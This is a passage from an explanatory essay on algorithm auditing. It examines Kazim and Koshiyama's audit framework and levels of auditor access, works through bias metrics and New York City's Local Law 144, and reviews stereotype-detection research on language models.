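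Power also affects who writes the principles. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from any African or South American country. Ratti defends the universality of principles by appealing to Beauchamp and Childress, who derive theirs from a "common morality" that applies to everyone. Even if such a morality exists, companies and governments in a few rich countries may not have described it correctly, and they may miss the harms that matter most elsewhere.

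The philosopher Rosalie Waelen would probably see less of a gap in the review. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she argues that the usual principles already concern power, because they are all meant to protect people's emancipation and empowerment. Transparency, for example, would give the bank's applicants a way to challenge a refusal. If she is right, Kazim and Koshiyama's scheme addresses power implicitly, through its principles. But engineers can easily lose sight of an implicit concern when they turn a principle into a test. The bank could meet a transparency requirement by sending each refused applicant a list of reasons, without giving anyone a way to contest them.

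Resseguier takes the opposite view in *Power and inequalities*, saying that mainstream AI ethics systematically neglects power relations and inequality. She connects this neglect with the complaint that AI ethics is ineffective. Her remedy is partly procedural, since she wants to place ethics within institutions that can make people comply, such as the research ethics process. Kazim and Koshiyama would call this governance. But a university's research ethics committee has the authority to stop a study before it starts, and the invented bank has given nobody that authority over its loan program.

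## From AI ethics to algorithm auditing

An algorithm audit is a structured assessment of an algorithm and its use against stated criteria. Kazim, Koshiyama and eighteen co-authors set out a framework for such audits in their 2021 preprint, "Towards Algorithm Auditing". A shorter article, "Algorithm Auditing", followed in the magazine *Computer* in 2022, and Koshiyama and colleagues published the full journal version in May 2024. In the closing remarks of that version, they cite the review for the idea that AI ethics developed in three phases, and list AI ethics among the related questions they have not covered extensively.

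### What the auditor examines

Koshiyama and colleagues divide the work into development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Developers document the system, and the auditor assesses how it behaves. If the auditor finds faults, the developers try to reduce them and the auditor assesses the system again. Assurance is the final declaration that the system conforms to a particular standard, practice or regulation. The assessment covers four kinds of risk:

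- **Bias:** the system may treat individuals or groups unfairly.
- **Explainability:** users and developers may not understand its decisions.
- **Robustness:** it may be inaccurate, unsafe or open to tampering.
- **Privacy:** it may leak personal data, or let an attacker work out whose data its developers used.

In a summary for the OECD's AI site, Koshiyama and colleagues add efficacy, or how well a system performs on new data. The journal version includes efficacy under robustness.

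The auditor looks for each risk at five stages: setting up the data and task, preparing the variables, choosing a model, testing and reporting, and running the system. To look for bias in a hiring tool, for example, an auditor would first check whether the training data included enough women. She would then check whether any variable, such as a career break, stood in for sex, and whether the developers had set fairness limits when they chose the model. She would compare the finished tool's results for men and women, and someone would have to keep comparing them after launch because the mix of applicants may change.

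Reducing one risk can increase another. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a chart showing the performance of each version of a model and the gap between the rates at which it selects two groups. They accept a gap of up to 0.1 in either direction and require a performance score of at least 0.53, which leaves only three versions. A stricter limit on the gap might leave none. They suggest that designers set such limits by consulting the business, the system's users, and relevant standards, regulations and best practice. For a hiring tool, the users are recruiters, so rejected applicants are not consulted and depend on regulations to protect their interests.

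### How much the auditor can see

People often describe audits as "white-box", where the auditor sees everything, or "black-box", where she sees only the inputs and outputs. Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, each adding something to the one before.

| Level | What the auditor has | Bias check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and staff, but no use of the model | Checklist | Sales forecasting |
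| 2. Model | The ability to run the model on made-up inputs | Attempts to provoke biased results | Cyber security |
| 3. Input | The real input data | Selection rates by group | Recruitment |
| 4. Outcome | What actually happened in each case | Error rates by group | Credit scoring |
| 5. Parameters | The ability to change the model's settings | Stability of the bias measures | Facial recognition |
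| 6. Learning goal | What the developers trained the model to optimise | Trade-off between bias and performance | Algorithmic trading |
| 7. White-box | Everything, including the type of model | Review of how developers chose and built the model | Self-driving vehicles |

Giving auditors more access allows a more detailed report but exposes more of the company's intellectual property. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore think full access suits internal auditors best. This creates a dilemma, because the auditors with the most access also work for the company.

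Volkswagen's emissions scandal, one of the examples in the abstract of the 2021 preprint, shows why an auditor's access matters. The cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. An auditor who could only test a hiring tool with made-up CVs might miss similar behaviour, and reading the code would give her a better chance of finding it.

### An audit in practice

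Kazim described the company's audits to Behrens in November 2022. The auditors first ask where a client uses the system and in what context, then who uses it and who in the business is responsible for it. They decide which risks are relevant and test for those. If they find a problem, they investigate it and recommend ways to reduce it. Once the client has carried out the recommendations, the auditors call the system "assured".

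The four technical tests match the four risks in the framework. The auditors also ask about governance: the purpose of the assessment, the state of the documentation, internal reporting, preparation for new regulations, and how well the company controls its systems. Kazim told Leavy that the auditors also consider whether an algorithm could damage the company's reputation.

Kazim would have auditors check a hiring system for privacy, explainability and bias. He saw no point in checking a trading algorithm for bias, and would look at its robustness and performance instead. A glitch in Knight Capital's trading system, another example from the preprint's abstract, cost the firm about $450 million, which supports his view.

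The choice of risks is sensible here but can go wrong in less obvious cases. An insurer might describe its pricing program as purely financial, even though the program charges more in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If the auditors accepted the description and skipped the bias test, no later step in the audit would correct the mistake.

### An invented bias test

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women for interview. The impact ratio divides the women's selection rate by the men's:

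0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6

US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) counts this rule and New York City's required impact ratios among the established measures in auditing. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the ratio does not show why. The table gives two situations that could produce the same result, assuming everyone the tool selected was qualified.

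| | Qualified men | Qualified women | Share of qualified men selected | Share of qualified women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 50 | 30 | 80% | 80% |
| Situation B | 50 | 50 | 80% | 48% |

In situation A, qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview. The employer may still need to ask why fewer qualified women applied, or whether its definition of "qualified" is fair. In situation B, the tool passes over more than half of the qualified women. An auditor can't tell the two situations apart without knowing who was qualified, which requires at least level 4 access, but Koshiyama and colleagues give recruitment as a typical use of level 3. Even at level 4, the employer usually has no results for the people it rejected, just as the bank has none for the applicants it refused.

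The sample size matters too. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If it had selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap.

The employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by interviewing eight more women. It could also interview ten fewer men, which would give 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 but would not benefit any woman.

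Other measures can also miss disparities. Koshiyama and colleagues offer the average odds difference as a measure of equal opportunity. It averages the gap between two groups' false positive rates (the share of unqualified people selected) and the gap between their true positive rates (the share of qualified people selected). Suppose a tool selects 30% of unqualified men and 10% of unqualified women, but 60% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women. The gaps are +20 and −20 percentage points, so they cancel out and the tool scores zero, the ideal result.

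For tools that give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if the top 20 scorers were all men and the employer interviewed only them, it would interview no women.

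### "Ethics is too contentious"

Kazim told Behrens that Holistic AI had stopped using the phrase "AI ethics" because ethics is "too contentious". He said that everyone has an ethical view and will argue for it, so a company that calls an algorithm ethical enters a political contest. Holistic AI switched to terms that businesses already understood, such as "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI", "AI risk management" and "auditing". Kazim also objected to leaving moral decisions to small groups of experts. He would keep ethics boards for cases that are legal but morally dubious, and use a systematic and transparent procedure for the rest.

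He is right that an auditing company has no special authority to settle moral disagreements. But renaming the work doesn't remove them. Someone must still decide whether 0.8 is the right threshold, which groups to compare and whether the tool should exist. A company could build a program that picks out employees likely to join a union, and the program could pass all four tests by being unbiased, explainable, robust and private.

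Kazim's description is also at odds with the framework. He told Behrens that the company was "not doing ethical assessments but tangible assessments of algorithms". Koshiyama and colleagues, including Kazim, define an audit as formal assurance that algorithms are "legal, ethical and safe". An auditor who makes no ethical assessment can't give assurance that an algorithm is ethical, only that it met standards someone else considered ethical.

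Auditing therefore continues the review's processes approach and adds an outsider to check the work. Koshiyama and colleagues place both ethics by design and technical auditing under governance. They leave the ethical judgement to whoever chooses the risks, measures and limits, usually the client or a legislator. This arrangement is reasonable if the audit report includes those choices and the reasons for them. If the report includes only an approval, readers may mistake the client's values for a technical finding.

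Auditors can also address ethics openly. *Auditing of AI* (2024) treats legal, ethical and technical auditing as three separate approaches. AstraZeneca's audit, which Mökander and Floridi followed, compared the company's practices with its published ethical principles. Such an audit at least makes the values easy to find and criticise.

### Objections to auditing

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the audited company had selected, paid or employed them. Kazim expects a market of "independent third parties" to do the auditing. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, uses "third-party" more narrowly, for audits by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company, which would exclude a paid audit by Holistic AI.

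Kazim replies, in effect, that auditors should agree on best practice and compete only on how they deliver it. This would make it harder for a client to shop for an easy test, but an auditor could still interpret a borderline result generously to keep the client. Kazim's procedure also creates another conflict of interest, because the auditors recommend repairs and then judge whether the repaired system is good enough. He compares the process to a medical diagnosis, but doctors don't usually certify their own treatments for the public. Koshiyama and colleagues leave open whether the body that issues certificates should be separate from the auditor.

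The lack of an agreed standard is just as serious. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reported in 2022 that auditors could enter the market without any check on their quality. It concluded that without common standards an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". By this test, Holistic AI was selling advice rather than assurance when Kazim described systems as "assured". He accepted that an agreed approach was still needed and thought a mature market was some years away.

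Koshiyama and colleagues expect general and industry-specific standards to fill the gap. One of their examples, ISO/IEC 22989, mainly defines terms, which helps auditors understand each other but doesn't tell them when a system should fail an audit. Assurance, as they describe it, is also narrower than the word suggests. It covers only the framework the auditor used, so a system could pass and still break another law.

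Kazim and Koshiyama concede most of the objection that measures hide values. They say that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, and that organisations should choose a definition case by case through their governance structures. They add that trade-offs between risks depend partly on the organisation's values and appetite for risk. This is accurate, but it leaves the choice to the organisation, which has the most to gain from a lenient definition.

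### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence of how audits work when a government requires them. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an independent bias audit within a year of using an automated hiring or promotion tool, publish information about the audit and notify candidates. They must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

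Koshiyama and colleagues praise such laws for settling how much access auditors get. They say Local Law 144 requires level 4, though by their own definitions an auditor can calculate an impact ratio at level 3. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds instead that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool in different ways and both comply with the law.

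*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a finding by Groves and colleagues that employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months. Some employers may not have used such tools, some may have thought the law didn't cover theirs, and others may have ignored it.

Weak enforcement probably contributed. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials had carried out inaccurate compliance reviews. In a sample of 32 companies, the city had found one potential breach and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).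 Penalties start at $500, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports, and a fine of that size is unlikely to worry a large employer.

These findings are about compliance and don't show whether audits make hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need to compare tools before and after their audits, or audited tools with similar unaudited ones. Employers could make this easier by releasing full audit reports. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that audit rules do not always require disclosure, which slows public learning about good practice.

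Auditors have found problems too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits under the New York law and built software to automate its tests. They work for an auditing firm, so they have an interest in the outcome. The difficulties they list include the reliability of the data, which groups the law covers and the impact ratio itself.

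Newer methods look beyond group averages. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool that tests whether an individual decision would have changed if the person had belonged to a different group. Someone still has to decide how large an effect should trigger a human review. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get too many cases and may overturn sound decisions, and if it is too high, they miss harm. A threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, which suggests that employers should not all use the same one.

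### Testing language models for stereotypes

Koshiyama and Kazim have since extended their work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Towards Auditing Large Language Models* (Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama, 2023) released a dataset of more than 50,000 text examples for training software to detect stereotypes. *HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expanded the dataset to 57,201 sentences and used it to build a detector. Koshiyama and Kazim are among the co-authors, and Holistic AI supported the research.

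King and colleagues wanted better coverage of nationalities and LGBTQ+ people. They filtered two existing datasets down to 1,778 stereotypical sentences, then used GPT-4 to write a neutral and an unrelated version of each. In one of the original sentences, a Zimbabwean terrorist plots to bomb an embassy. In the neutral version, an activist plans a demonstration, and in the unrelated version, an author plots to cook the embassy. People reviewed the new sentences.

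They then trained ALBERT-V2, a small language model, to label sentences as stereotypical or not. They scored it by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed stereotypes and false alarms and gives the two labels equal weight. ALBERT-V2 scored 81.5%, close to the 82.8% of BERT, a larger model. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the dataset, scored 68.1%. King and colleagues say that training ALBERT-V2 produced about 200 times less carbon dioxide than training BERT, but the figures they report, 2.88 and 270.68 grams, differ by a factor of about 94.

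The overall score doesn't show how much the detector's results varied by type of stereotype. It scored 96.5% on LGBTQ+ stereotypes, 72.8% on profession stereotypes and 65.4% on gender stereotypes. The LGBTQ+ score may be high partly because the test sentences were easy. A much simpler program that weights words by how often they occur scored 95.6% on the new LGBTQ+ sentences after training on similar ones, so the wording alone may be enough to classify them. Sentences about racial minorities made up only about 1% of the dataset.

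HEARTS also estimates which words led to each decision, using two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. Where human annotators had marked the decisive word, LIME ranked the same word first in 64.4% of cases. The two methods agreed more closely when LIME matched the annotators than when it didn't, so an auditor can treat disagreement between them as a sign that an explanation may be unreliable.

King and colleagues then used the detector to audit 16 language models released between 2023 and 2025. They took 35 stereotypical sentences, removed the stereotypical part and asked every model to complete each sentence 30 times. The share of answers that the detector labelled as stereotypical ranged from about 35% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 58% (Llama 3 70B). Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

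The audit needed only level 2 access, so outsiders could repeat it without a company's permission. Each model's 1,050 answers came from only 35 prompts, so the results are less precise than the number of answers might suggest. The results are also affected by the detector's mistakes, which are most common for gender, the subject of the invented hiring test. A recruiter would learn little from the results about how a model ranks real applicants.

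Other recent work by the group raises the question of what counts as fair. Guan, Demchak and colleagues (2025), in *SAGED*, measured how favourably four models wrote about the G20 countries and reported that all were notably biased against countries such as Russia. But a model might write less favourably about a country because of its government's actions, and equal warmth towards every government is not obviously fair. A related method, *MPF* (2025), adjusts a model's answers to match a chosen baseline. Its developers tested it with two baselines, one of complete equality and one taken from human resources staff who favoured graduates of top universities. It worked with both, so an employer could use it to reproduce a bias as well as to reduce one.
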